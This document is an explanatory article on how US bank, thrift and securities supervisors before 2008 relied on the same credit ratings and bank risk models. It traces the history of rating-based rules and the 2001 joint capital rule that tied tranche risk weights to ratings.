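# Shared reliance on credit ratings and bank risk models by US financial supervisors before 2008

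## Who supervised American finance before 2008, and what did they measure?

Before the financial crisis of 2008, several public agencies supervised American banks, thrifts (savings institutions that lend mainly against homes), investment banks and insurers to keep them solvent. Their duties overlapped, and the largest firms had several supervisors. Many of those firms were building up large holdings of mortgage securities, whose payments come from pools of home loans. Almost no supervisor required a firm to limit those holdings before they began to lose value in 2007.

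The losses spread beyond a few careless firms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the crisis, concluded in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) that trillions of dollars of risky mortgages were throughout the financial system by the time the losses came. Why did so many supervisors miss this danger or let it pass?

Part of the answer may be what the supervisors measured. They judged the risk of mortgage securities largely by the same credit ratings, which are grades that private companies give to debt. Most of them judged the risk of trading portfolios by statistical models that the firms they supervised had built. Shared reliance means that several supervisors depend on the same measure or source of evidence.

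Credit ratings are only part of the answer. In its 2011 report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations complained that securities regulators let investment banks deal in securities backed by high-risk mortgages as long as the ratings were high. Its complaint about bank regulators, which did not involve ratings, was that they let banks make high-risk loans as long as the loans were profitable and the banks sold them quickly.

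### The agencies

A bank's charter determined who supervised it, and the bank could choose its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with national charters. A bank with a state charter had two supervisors, its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve (the Fed), if the bank joined the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), if it did not. Thrifts had their own regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC, the Fed, the FDIC and the OTS were the four federal bank agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers.

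The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the institutions under each supervisor. The numbers here come from its *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), and the founding dates come from its *Financial Regulation* (2009).

| Supervisor | Founded | Institutions it supervised directly, 2005 | Parent groups it supervised, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 1863 | 1,933 national banks | none |
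| Fed | 1913 | 907 state banks inside the Federal Reserve System | 5,154 bank holding companies |
| FDIC | 1933 | 5,245 state banks outside the System; backup supervisor of every insured bank and thrift | none |
| SEC | 1934 | 6,300 broker-dealers, together with the industry's self-regulatory bodies | 5 investment bank groups |
| OTS | 1989 | 866 thrifts | 476 thrift holding companies |
| State insurance regulators | varies | 8,794 insurers | varies by state |

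The last column matters most for the crisis. A large financial firm was usually a group, in which a parent or holding company owned a bank, a broker-dealer, perhaps an insurer, and dozens or hundreds of other companies. Three federal agencies supervised such groups as a whole. The Fed supervised Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. OTS supervised the thrift lender Washington Mutual, the insurer AIG, General Electric and General Motors, the last three because each owned a thrift. The SEC supervised Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, which had all joined its voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program after 2004.

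Merrill Lynch was on two of these lists because it owned a thrift and had volunteered for the SEC's program. GAO found that the SEC and OTS had no effective way to decide which of them was accountable for the groups they both supervised.

The three agencies differed in how strictly they supervised. The Fed kept a team of between 3 and 11 people on each of its largest and most complex groups, and it set a capital requirement for any bank holding company with $500 million or more in assets. OTS set no fixed capital requirement for a parent company and asked only for a "prudential" amount. The SEC assigned three analysts to each investment bank, and each analyst covered at least two banks. They worked off site and met each bank's risk managers at least once a month. Because the SEC's program was voluntary, the agency could not bring an enforcement case against a firm for breaking the program's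 rules, but it could attach conditions, raise the firm's capital charge, or threaten to remove it from the program.

The investment banks went to the SEC because, from 2005, European law required large financial conglomerates operating in Europe to have a supervisor for the whole group. An American firm could meet the requirement with an American supervisor that European authorities judged equivalent. None of the investment banks picked the Fed. Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011) reports that Fed staff were puzzled by this and prepared an internal study in January 2008, for which they interviewed five firms already under the Fed and four that had gone elsewhere. Fortune's writer thought it obvious that firms go to the regulator least likely to demand prudence.

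Each agency was responsible for its own institutions. In January 2009, GAO noted that the law still gave no regulator the task of assessing risk across the whole financial system.

### From a home loan to a capital requirement

All four bank agencies examined banks with the same framework, CAMELS. Examiners graded capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (sound) to 5 (unsound). The grades for capital and asset quality depended directly on how risky the examiner judged the bank's assets to be. An examiner could judge an ordinary loan by reading the borrower's file, but this was harder for a mortgage security, which depended on thousands of borrowers several steps removed from the bank.

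The first step is securitization, in which a bank pools a few thousand home loans and sells claims on the payments. The bank divides these claims, called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), into ranked layers called tranches. Payments go to the top tranche first, and losses hit the bottom tranche first. Rating agencies then grade each tranche from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB, the lowest investment grade, to BB and below.

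Suppose a $100 million pool of loans is divided into an $80 million AAA tranche, AA and A tranches totaling $12 million, a $5 million BBB tranche, and a $3 million unrated bottom layer, the equity. If borrowers fail to repay $2 million, only the equity investors lose money. If they fail to repay $8 million, the equity and the BBB tranche are worthless, but investors in the higher tranches still get paid in full.

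Investors wanted the AAA tranches much more than the BBB ones, so Wall Street securitized again. It used collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securitizations whose pools often consisted of tranches from earlier mortgage securitizations.

```
 HOME LOANS          RMBS TRANCHES            CDO TRANCHES

                     +-----------+
                     | AAA       |            +--------------+
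 thousands of        | AA, A     |            | super-senior |
 loans in     -----> | BBB       | ---------> | AAA          |
 one pool            | equity    |     +----> | AA to BB     |
                     +-----------+     |      | equity       |


|      +--------------+
 BBB tranches from many other pools ---+

 In each stack the top is paid first and the bottom loses first.
```

*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes the reasoning for giving mostly AAA ratings to securities built from BBB tranches. Securities firms argued, and the rating agencies accepted, that if one BBB tranche went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

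In the same invented example, suppose a CDO buys the $5 million BBB tranche from each of a hundred pools, $500 million in all, and issues $350 million of its own debt at AAA or better. If ten of the pools lose 8%, the CDO loses $50 million, which its lower layers absorb. If all hundred pools lose 8%, every BBB tranche is worthless, and so is all the CDO's debt, including the $350 million at the top. The pools' original AAA tranches still lose nothing. Two securities with the same AAA grade can therefore cause very different losses for a bank when house prices fall nationwide. Coval et al. (2009) showed that modest errors in the estimates used to calculate such grades are enough to give an AAA tranche a real chance of default.

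The top layer of a CDO, the super-senior tranche, ranked above other AAA layers, and before 2007 almost everyone treated it as nearly risk-free.

A rating might have remained one opinion among several. It did not, because of its effect on capital. Capital is the money in a bank that belongs to its owners rather than its creditors, and so it is what absorbs losses. A capital requirement is the minimum that a supervisor demands against the bank's assets. For American banks the basic figure was 8%, after an adjustment for risk:

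required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the asset

The risk weight is a percentage meant to reflect the asset's risk. A $100 million business loan had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed $8 million of capital. A $100 million tranche with a weight of 20% needed $1.6 million. From the start of 2002, a rule that the four bank agencies had issued together in 2001 gave a 20% weight to tranches with one of the top two ratings, which made the credit rating a direct input to the capital calculation.

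Supervisors also used a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for the assets' estimated risk. A bank needed a ratio of at least 5% to count as "well capitalized". At that rate, it needed $5 million of capital to hold the $100 million tranche, whatever the tranche's rating.

A bank could look strong by its risk-based capital ratio and weaker by its leverage ratio. At the end of 2006 Citibank, the main bank in the Citigroup group, had a total risk-based capital ratio of 12.4%, above the 10% required for "well capitalized" status, and the rating agency Moody's gave the bank its top grade around that time. But its leverage ratio had been falling. The OCC (2010), in an appendix on Citibank written for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported that it had lowered the bank's capital grade for that reason. At least one supervisor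 therefore had a measure that did not depend on ratings and that correctly showed the bank's capital position weakening.

Supervisors also used value-at-risk (VaR) for portfolios that firms held for trading. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period, such as one trading day in a hundred. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC built it into capital rules for banks with large trading books, and the SEC did the same for the investment banks in 2004. OTS relied on ratings, as the others did, but never adopted the VaR rule. GAO read the records of the SEC's monthly meetings with the investment banks and found that the meetings covered movements in VaR and changes to the risk models.

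### Citigroup and its supervisors

Citigroup had dealings with every supervisor in the table. The Fed supervised the parent company. The OCC supervised Citibank, which held about half of the group's assets in 2006, and the FDIC insured Citibank's deposits. The SEC was the main supervisor of the American broker-dealer, Citigroup Global Markets. The OTS supervised a Citigroup thrift in California until Citibank absorbed it in October 2006. The Fed and the states both supervised CitiFinancial, which made subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). State insurance regulators supervised some of the smaller companies, and Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised the London broker-dealer.

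The supervisors had plenty of staff. The OCC alone kept about 50 examiners at Citibank and could call on 40 economists and mathematicians with doctorates to check a bank's risk models.

The trouble arose where one supervisor's responsibility ended and another's began. From late 2004 Citigroup's management expanded the business of building CDOs, which it ran from the broker-dealer, supervised by the SEC. The broker-dealer packaged RMBS into CDOs and financed the safest, "super-senior" layer of some of them by selling commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt that the CDO had to keep renewing. Buyers of the paper wanted to know what would happen if nobody would renew it. So Citibank, supervised by the OCC, issued "liquidity puts", promises to provide the money itself if the market dried up. This moved the risk of the super-senior layer from the broker-dealer to the bank, and so from the SEC's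 supervision to the OCC's.

The OCC could see Citibank's puts but little of what lay behind them, because the law restricted its power to examine a bank's sister companies. Its examiners had no direct knowledge of the loans in the CDOs. They knew that the ratings were the highest possible and saw that the puts resembled other support that banks routinely gave at low risk, so they judged the risk to be low. Over the next few years, riskier subprime loans went into the CDOs, but the top ratings did not change. In August 2007 the commercial paper stopped selling, the puts came due, and Citibank ended up with $25 billion of super-senior exposure.

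The OCC wrote this account after the event and had every reason to emphasize the parts of Citigroup it was not allowed to examine. That legal barrier may explain why its examiners relied on ratings, but Citigroup's own management could have looked at any loan in any CDO. Management also considered losses on the puts extremely remote, partly because, by the OCC's account, the exposure ranked above the highest AAA rating. Better access would have helped the OCC only if its examiners had used it to look past the ratings, which Citigroup's management did not do.

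### Two sets of eyes

It was reasonable to expect overlapping supervisors to do better than one. *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary paper by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, presents the argument that two supervisors are more likely than one to uncover an important problem at a large and complicated firm. It also presents the opposing complaints that firms can shop for the most lenient regulator, and that divided responsibility leaves gaps in some places and duplication in others.

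The benefit of having several supervisors also depends on their mistakes being unrelated. If three supervisors each have a 20% chance of missing a certain danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now add one measure that all three trust, with a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the danger from everybody. Write *c* for that chance, *p* for each supervisor's own chance of a miss when the measure is sound, and *n* for the number of supervisors:

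probability that all miss = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

The answer is now about 10.7% with three supervisors and about 10.0% with six. Even a hundred supervisors could not bring it below 10%, because extra supervisors reduce only the second term. The numbers are made up, but other numbers would also produce a floor.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because something they all depend on fails. For example, if three backup pumps draw power from the same cable, a fault in that cable stops all three.

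Besides ratings and models, American supervisors relied on each other's reports. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers combine in one group, told the Fed to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on the examinations of the agencies that supervised a group's securities and insurance companies. The FDIC assigned its own CAMELS grades to each insured bank but drew heavily on the findings of the bank's main regulator. According to GAO, the Fed spent only 2 to 2.5 hours a year on each of about 4,325 small holding companies and generally derived its grades from the bank examiners' work.

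Much of this shared reliance was deliberate, and there were decent reasons for it. If each agency had measured risk in its own way, a firm could have moved its assets to whichever agency was most lenient. Common measures also make firms comparable, and SEC staff told GAO they liked using the international bank capital standards for this reason. In March 2007, GAO concluded that the Fed, OTS and the SEC were generally meeting the international criteria for supervising whole groups. Most of its seven recommendations concerned clearer objectives, less duplication and more consistent treatment of firms, which were sensible aims for an auditor but would also have made the supervisors more alike.

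Supervisors' reliance on the same measures would make the 2008 crisis a common-cause failure only if those measures were badly wrong and supervisors failed to act because they believed them. Some supervisors saw the danger in other ways and still did nothing, and better measures would not have solved that problem.

### Timeline, 1975 to September 2008

- **1975:** The SEC writes credit ratings into its capital rule for broker-dealers and accepts only those of a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO).
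- **1988:** Bank supervisors from the leading economies agree on the first Basel capital standards, the source of the 8% requirement and of risk weights.
- **1989:** Congress creates OTS, amid a wave of more than 1,000 thrift failures.
- **1996:** The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC adopt a capital rule for large trading books that uses the banks' own VaR models. OTS does not take part.
- **1999:** The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act allows banks, securities firms and insurers to combine, each part keeping its own supervisor.
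- **2000:** Congress bars federal agencies from regulating most swaps, including the credit default swaps that later insured many CDOs.
- **2001:** The four bank agencies tie the capital requirement for a tranche to its credit rating.
- **2004:** The SEC opens the CSE program to the large investment banks.
- **October 2006:** Federal bank regulators issue guidance on high-risk home loans. As *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* points out, nobody could enforce it in court.
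- **July 2007:** Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest rating agencies, begin to downgrade subprime RMBS by the hundred.
- **August 2007:** Citibank has to honor its liquidity puts.
- **March 2008:** JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear Stearns with federal help. The sale averted a catastrophe for the time being, in the judgment of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008*, another chapter of its report.
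- **July 2008:** The Fed issues lending rules that bind mortgage lenders of every kind, under a power it has held since 1994.
- **September 2008:** The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on the 15th, and the Fed rescues AIG the next day. OTS closes Washington Mutual on the 25th. On the 26th the SEC announces the end of the CSE program.

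## How did credit ratings become part of financial regulation?

Credit ratings began as a product for investors. John Moody published the first ones, for railroad bonds, in 1909, and three more firms entered the business between 1916 and 1924. According to a history from the Mercatus Center, these firms sold their grades to bond investors in manuals. Investors could stop buying the manuals if they found the grades useless.

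Bank supervisors gave credit ratings legal force during the Depression. According to Frank Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the OCC let national banks in 1931 keep a bond on their books at its purchase price if it was rated BBB or better. Banks had to write down lower-rated bonds. Bond prices had been falling, so a BBB rating could spare a bank from reporting a loss.

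In 1936 the OCC banned banks from buying "distinctly and predominantly speculative" bonds. A note to the ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of these words, and to at least two manuals in case of doubt. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues fell under the ban. Rating agencies had previously rated bonds only after their sale, but issuers now had a reason to get a rating before selling.

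Bankers protested this delegation to private agencies, which the Missouri Bankers Association called "unprecedented in our history and wholly unwarranted by their records in the past". Other critics predicted that banks would buy a bond because of its rating and then stop worrying about it. The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments and that he did not intend to delegate that responsibility to the rating services.

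### What a good rating was worth

State insurance regulators followed in the 1930s and 1940s by linking insurers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held, according to a Cato Institute article. By the late 1990s, the regulators' national association was sorting bonds into six classes. Partnoy gives the capital charge for each class, shown here for a $100 million holding.

| Rating of the bonds | Capital the insurer needed |
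|---|---|
| AAA to A- | $0.3 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | $1 million |
| BB+ to BB- | $2 million |
| B+ to B- | $4.5 million |
| CCC+ to C- | $10 million |
| D (in or near default) | $30 million |

The SEC followed in 1975, when it used credit ratings in its net capital rule for broker-dealers. To calculate its capital, a broker-dealer takes its net worth and subtracts a percentage of the value of each security it owns. This percentage, called a haircut, allows for a fall in price. The SEC set a smaller haircut for bonds rated investment grade by a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), a term it introduced solely for this purpose. With invented haircuts of 5% for rated bonds and 15% for others, holding $100 million of bonds would reduce the firm's capital by $5 million if they had the rating and $15 million if they didn't. According to the SEC's *Report on the Role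 and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), highly rated bonds received smaller haircuts because they were usually easier to sell and less volatile in price.

Other rules soon relied on ratings from nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). In 1984, to widen the market for mortgage securities, Congress created a favored legal category for those with one of the top two ratings from at least one NRSRO. Banks, insurers and pension funds could then hold these securities much as they held Treasury bonds, unless a state passed a law against it. In 1989 Congress used NRSRO ratings to define the "investment grade" corporate bonds that thrifts could own. The SEC also let issuers of investment-grade asset-backed securities register them on a short form, which saved time and paperwork.

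Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and aim to keep their shares at $1, show how a rating rule affected a market. The SEC limited these funds to debt with one of the top two short-term ratings, or unrated debt of similar quality. From 1991, a fund could put no more than 5% of its assets into the lower of the two grades. Partnoy cites a Federal Reserve study by Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, which found that funds held $24.7 billion of this second-grade commercial paper in late 1989, about 8% of their assets, and only $23 million two years later. Between June 1990 and February 1991, the extra interest that second-grade companies paid over top-grade ones rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points.

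A recession and several defaults may explain part of that rise. The funds also went much further than the law required, perhaps partly because they feared bad publicity; they could still have held 5%. But a company that lost its top grade clearly lost many of its lenders.

### Three approved raters

The SEC's 1975 rule did not define "NRSRO". SEC staff, after consulting the commissioners, decided that Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch qualified. Any other agency had to ask for a "no-action letter", in which the staff promised not to recommend enforcement against broker-dealers that used its ratings to calculate their capital. The staff looked at the agency's finances, analysts, independence and procedures, but gave the most weight to whether the main users of ratings in the United States already considered its ratings credible and reliable.

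The Senate Banking Committee's 2006 report *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* called this a "Catch 22", because an agency needed national recognition to get the status and could not become nationally recognized without it. A large Japanese agency told the committee that it had been trying to get the status for ten years. SEC staff approved four newcomers between 1982 and 1991, but mergers and takeovers absorbed them all, and in January 2003 only the original three were left. The SEC then admitted the Canadian agency Dominion in February 2003 and A.M. Best in March 2005, both by letter.

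In 2006 Moody's and S&P earned about 80% of the industry's revenue, and they rated more than 99% of the publicly traded debt and preferred stock in the United States. Supervisors who relied on ratings were therefore relying mainly on two companies. Most issuers bought at least two ratings, so Moody's and S&P had little need to compete with each other. Sean Egan, who ran a smaller rival, told the committee that when one of them joined a deal, the other soon followed and both got paid.

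Issuers paid for the ratings of their own bonds. The leading agencies had relied on investors' subscriptions until about 1970, when they began to charge issuers and publish the ratings for free. By the mid-2000s, roughly 90% of their revenue came from issuers, according to a later paper by Partnoy quoted in the blog post *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*. The agencies admitted the conflict of interest but told the Senate committee that they managed it. They said that their analysts did not personally profit from rating decisions and could not own the securities they covered, and that each issuer supplied less than 1% of an agency's revenue.

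### The regulatory license

Partnoy thinks that what issuers were really buying was a legal privilege, which he calls a regulatory license. He explains the idea with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers have no reason to trust the company except its record, so if it gives good grades to bad meat, it loses its business. Then the government decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. Every seller now needs the grade, whether or not shoppers believe it. The company can charge more and be less careful, as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval. In short:

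value of a rating = value of its information + value of the legal privileges it unlocks

If the second term is large enough, a rating will sell even when the first is close to zero.

Partnoy relies mainly on historical evidence. Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, both times just after regulators had written them into new rules. The first rise came even though the crash had just discredited ratings. From 1940 to 1973, both the rules and the importance of ratings changed little. In Britain, where the law gave companies less reason to want a rating, S&P rated only 35 companies as late as 1989.

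This is suggestive, but much else changed after 1973. The Senate committee attributed the agencies' growth partly to the enormous growth of the bond market. Partnoy says that issuers began paying for ratings when the rating-based rules arrived, but the committee dates the switch to around 1970, before the SEC created the NRSRO category in 1975. The SEC's rule may have helped keep the issuer-pays model going, but it can't have started it.

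Partnoy's better support came from Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president at Moody's, who told an SEC conference in 1995 that rating-based rules were harming his industry. He described an insurer that wants the high interest on a junk bond without the high capital charge. If an agency lowers its standards and rates the bond investment grade, the agency and the investment banker earn their fees, the issuer sells its debt, and the insurer avoids the charge. Everyone in the deal, including the insurer, knows the bond is junk, but the false rating misleads the supervisor, who uses it to decide how much capital the insurer needs.

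In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied how bond yields changed after the SEC approved Dominion in 2003. The approval changed the legal status of Dominion's ratings but added no new information about the companies it rated. Even so, a Dominion rating one notch higher was associated with a cost of debt 0.39 percentage points lower, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of borrowing.

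The effect of the SEC's approval of Dominion came from cases where Dominion's rating was better than the others. Kisgen and Strahan also found that it was larger near the boundary of investment grade, where a legal privilege was most likely to be at stake. This suggests that the effect came from the legal privileges tied to ratings rather than from investors trusting Dominion more. If investors had trusted Dominion more, its low ratings should have hurt companies about as much as its high ones helped.

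Ratings did track default risk. Partnoy himself cites a study by W. Braddock Hickman, who found that about 10% of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, against more than 40% of those graded Ba, the first grade below investment grade. The Senate committee reported ten-year default rates of well under 1% for AAA securities and about 45% for B. But Partnoy argues that agencies often changed a rating only after the bad news was public, so their record overstates their ability to predict defaults. For example, all three agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001.

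Regulators could also say that they had no better option that took as few resources. One legal scholar, whom Partnoy quotes and disagrees with, argued that ratings saved federal regulators' resources because regulators were less well equipped to analyze securities. When the SEC asked the public in 1994 whether to keep using NRSRO ratings, most of the 25 letters it received were in favor. A few of the letter writers suggested statistical models or credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for taking on a borrower's risk.

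Partnoy also wanted regulators to use credit spreads, which are public and move as soon as investors change their minds. But spreads are reliable only for bonds that people trade, and regulators who all used them would still have shared one measure. Investors trusted the top layers of mortgage CDOs too, so the spreads on those would probably have given little warning.

The agencies' ratings ranked corporate bonds fairly well, so Partnoy overstates his case when he writes that the agencies no longer needed much of a reputation for quality. But Congress and the regulators gave the same privileges to ratings of mortgage securities, a much newer product. A good record of rating railroads and manufacturers was weak evidence that the agencies could rate these securities well.

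The economist Lawrence White, who sat on the board of the federal thrift regulator from 1986 to 1989, argues in *Markets* (2010) that regulators had outsourced their judgments to the rating agencies, which virtually guaranteed that the agencies' mistakes would do serious harm. This argument doesn't depend on the agencies' motives, so it is closer to the problem of shared reliance. Even an honest and skillful agency will sometimes be wrong, and the rules ensured that banks, insurers and funds would all act on the same error.

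### Who checked the raters?

SEC staff examined an agency when it applied for approval but did very little afterwards. As far as the Senate committee could tell, the SEC carried out its only comprehensive inspections of the agencies in 2002, after Enron and 27 years after it first approved them. Its examiners reported that the agencies cooperated poorly in handing over documents. Investors could not easily hold the agencies to account either, because an SEC rule exempted NRSROs from the liability that other experts faced for statements in a securities offering, and the First Amendment further protected their opinions.

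The SEC knew that its oversight of rating agencies was limited. It debated the matter in 1992 without reaching agreement, consulted the public in 1994, and in 1997 proposed a formal definition and application process that it never adopted. Many commenters opposed closer supervision. A committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC that the market "effectively and efficiently regulates NRSROs", although Partnoy thought the rules had weakened market discipline.

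By the time of the four bank agencies' 2001 rule, regulators' reasons for relying on ratings had become circular. Bank and insurance regulators trusted a rating because it came from an agency on the SEC's list. SEC staff put an agency on the list because investors trusted it. And many investors used the ratings because regulators required them to. In principle the buyer was still responsible, as O'Connor had insisted in 1936, and the manager of a money market fund had to judge separately that each investment carried minimal risk. But no public body had the job of checking whether the ratings were accurate.

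In September 2006, Congress passed the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act*, which replaced the staff letters with registration. Agencies had to publish their methods, conflicts of interest and statistics on how their past ratings had performed. The SEC normally had 90 days to approve an application or begin proceedings to refuse it. It also gained the power to inspect agencies, write rules on conflicts of interest, and suspend or expel an agency that lacked the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity".

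The same law barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. The Senate committee had strengthened this protection in August 2006. One argument for it was that a government that dictates rating methods could pressure the agencies or lead them all to rate the same way. But the SEC could then punish an agency only for departing from its published method, and could do nothing about a bad method that the agency followed. The act also made it illegal for an agency to suggest that the government had approved its abilities, though dozens of government rules still depended on the agencies' ratings.

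The new system took effect in June 2007. Moody's and S&P began their mass downgrades of subprime mortgage securities the following month.

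## How did the 2001 joint rule tie bank capital to ratings?

On November 29, 2001, the four bank agencies published a joint rule that based a bank's capital requirement for a securitization tranche on the tranche's credit rating. The rule covered banks, thrifts and bank holding companies, and it took effect on January 1, 2002. Its text and preamble are in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001).

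The old rules required banks to hold very different amounts of capital for the same risk, which gave the agencies a good reason to change them. The agencies asked the public about this problem in 1990, and in 1994 they first suggested using credit ratings as part of the solution.

### One risk, two charges

A bank that sells loans often promises to cover the first losses on them, which makes investors more willing to buy. Regulators call this promise recourse. When a bank makes the same promise about loans that another company is selling, regulators call it a direct credit substitute. The FDIC's *Final Rule to Amend the Regulatory Capital Treatment of Recourse Arrangements* (2001), a letter to the heads of banks, explains both terms and notes that banks use such promises to protect investors from losses.

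Under the old rules, the capital a bank held against a promise to cover loan losses depended on who had sold the loans. If the bank sold $100 million of business loans and promised to cover the first $20 million of losses, it had to hold capital against all $100 million, which came to $8 million. If another company sold the loans and the bank made the same promise, the bank had to hold capital against only the $20 million, which came to $1.6 million, even though it could lose the same amount in both cases.

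Some banks took advantage of the difference by setting up conduits, separate companies that borrowed by selling commercial paper and lent the money to the banks' own corporate customers. The bank covered a conduit's first losses with a letter of credit, so it carried much the same risk as if it had made the loans itself but held far less capital.

The rules of the thrift regulator, OTS, also differed from those of the other three agencies. A thrift that bought a junior tranche generally had to hold capital against that tranche and every tranche above it, as if it owned all the loans, while a bank held capital against only the tranche it bought. For the safest mortgage tranches, banks had to hold more capital than thrifts, because OTS gave those tranches a 20% risk weight and the other agencies gave them 50%.

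In some cases the old rules also required too much capital. In their 1997 proposal, the four agencies gave the example of a bank that divides $100 million of business loans into an $80 million AAA tranche, a $9 million BBB tranche and an $11 million unrated tranche. It keeps the unrated tranche and sells each of the others to a different bank. Before the sale, the loans require $8 million of capital. Afterwards the three banks together need $15.12 million, although the loans are no riskier.

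### The options the agencies dropped

The 1990 request for comments drew about 150 letters. In May 1994 the agencies published a first proposal, which mentioned credit ratings only as an idea for a later rule. They soon adopted one part because Congress had ordered it. Under that part, a bank that sold loans with recourse would never have to hold more capital against them than it could lose under the recourse agreement.

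In November 1997 the agencies made a full proposal, with 25 questions for the public. AAA tranches would get a 20% risk weight. For tranches with lower investment-grade ratings, the agencies offered two options. Under the "face value" option, a bank would apply a 100% weight to the tranche it held. Under "modified gross-up", it would apply a 50% weight to that tranche plus every tranche senior to it.

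The agencies suggested modified gross-up because they thought ratings could understate the risk of thin tranches. In their example, a pool of $1,050 in business loans backs a $1,000 security, and the other $50 absorbs the first losses. A rating agency rates the security BBB. Splitting the security then creates a $900 senior tranche, rated AAA, and a $100 junior tranche. The junior tranche is still rated BBB because, like the original security, it starts to lose money once losses pass $50.

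The $100 junior tranche is riskier than the original $1,000 security, though both are rated BBB. If the pool loses $100, each loses $50, which is 5% of the original security's value and half of the junior tranche's.

Some rating agencies graded only the probability of a loss, so their ratings did not reflect this difference. Others graded the expected loss, which also depends on the size of losses, but the regulators doubted that even this was enough for setting capital. They compared a security that is equally likely to lose $7 or $13 with one that is equally likely to lose nothing or $20. Both have an expected loss of $10, but a bank needs more capital for the second because capital is there to absorb unexpectedly large losses.

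The $100 junior tranche would have needed $8 of capital under the face value option and $40 under modified gross-up, the same as the whole $1,000 security. The CDOs of the following decade consisted largely of thin BBB tranches like this one, so the regulators had described an important part of the danger almost ten years before the mass downgrades of 2007.

Their proposal also compared the options for a $100 million pool of home loans. The last column below applies the final 2001 rule's weights to the same tranches. Amounts are required capital in millions of dollars.

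| Tranche | Old thrift rule | Old bank rule | Face value option | Modified gross-up option | 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $97 million, AAA | 1.552 | 3.880 | 1.552 | 1.552 | 1.552 |
| $1.5 million, A | 1.500 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 1.500 | 0.060 |
| $0.75 million, BBB | 0.750 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.750 | 0.060 |
| $0.75 million, unrated | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Total | 4.552 | 4.810 | 2.482 | 4.552 | 2.422 |

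The agencies said they wanted consistent treatment, and for this pool they achieved it by choosing low charges. The AAA tranche got the old thrift charge and the BBB tranche got the old bank charge, in each case the lower of the two. The A tranche got a charge lower than either group's old one. Choosing the higher charge each time would have made the rules just as consistent.

A fair objection to modified gross-up was that it could require more capital for a pool's tranches than for the loans themselves. The loans in this pool needed $4 million of capital if a bank held them whole, but modified gross-up would have required $4.552 million if banks held all the tranches. The agencies worried in 1997 that the method might require too much capital in such cases, and they dropped it in 2000.

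The regulators dropped two other ideas at the same time. Under the "ratings benchmark", they would have written their own criteria for judging a tranche, based on those of the rating agencies. Under the "historical losses" approach, a bank would have used data on past losses. Both ideas were meant only for untraded tranches, so neither would have replaced ratings for the mortgage securities banks bought on the market.

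The March 2000 proposal extended the 20% weight from AAA tranches to AA ones and gave A tranches a 50% weight. FindLaw's *U. S. Bank Regulators Propose Revised Risk-Based Capital Rules* also describes a new capital charge on securitized credit-card debt, which the agencies dropped after every commenter who discussed it opposed it. In September 2000 the agencies made a separate proposal about the risky pieces that banks kept after selling loans. They received 32 comments on the March proposal and 34 on the September one, and combined both proposals in the final rule. Commenters generally liked the use of ratings but disliked the higher capital charges on the pieces that banks kept.

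In January 2001 the Basel Committee, the international body that issued the 1988 standards, published a plan that also used outside credit ratings to set capital for securitizations. The American agencies said their rule was consistent with it.

### The risk weights

The final rule had these weights for tranches with long-term ratings:

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million tranche |
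|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |
| B or lower, or unrated | no fixed weight | depends on the type of tranche |

The capital charge for a tranche in the last row depended on how the bank had acquired it. If the bank had kept the tranche after selling its own loans, it usually needed a dollar of capital for every dollar of the tranche. If it had bought the tranche from someone else, it had to hold capital against that tranche and all the tranches above it, up to the most the bank could lose.

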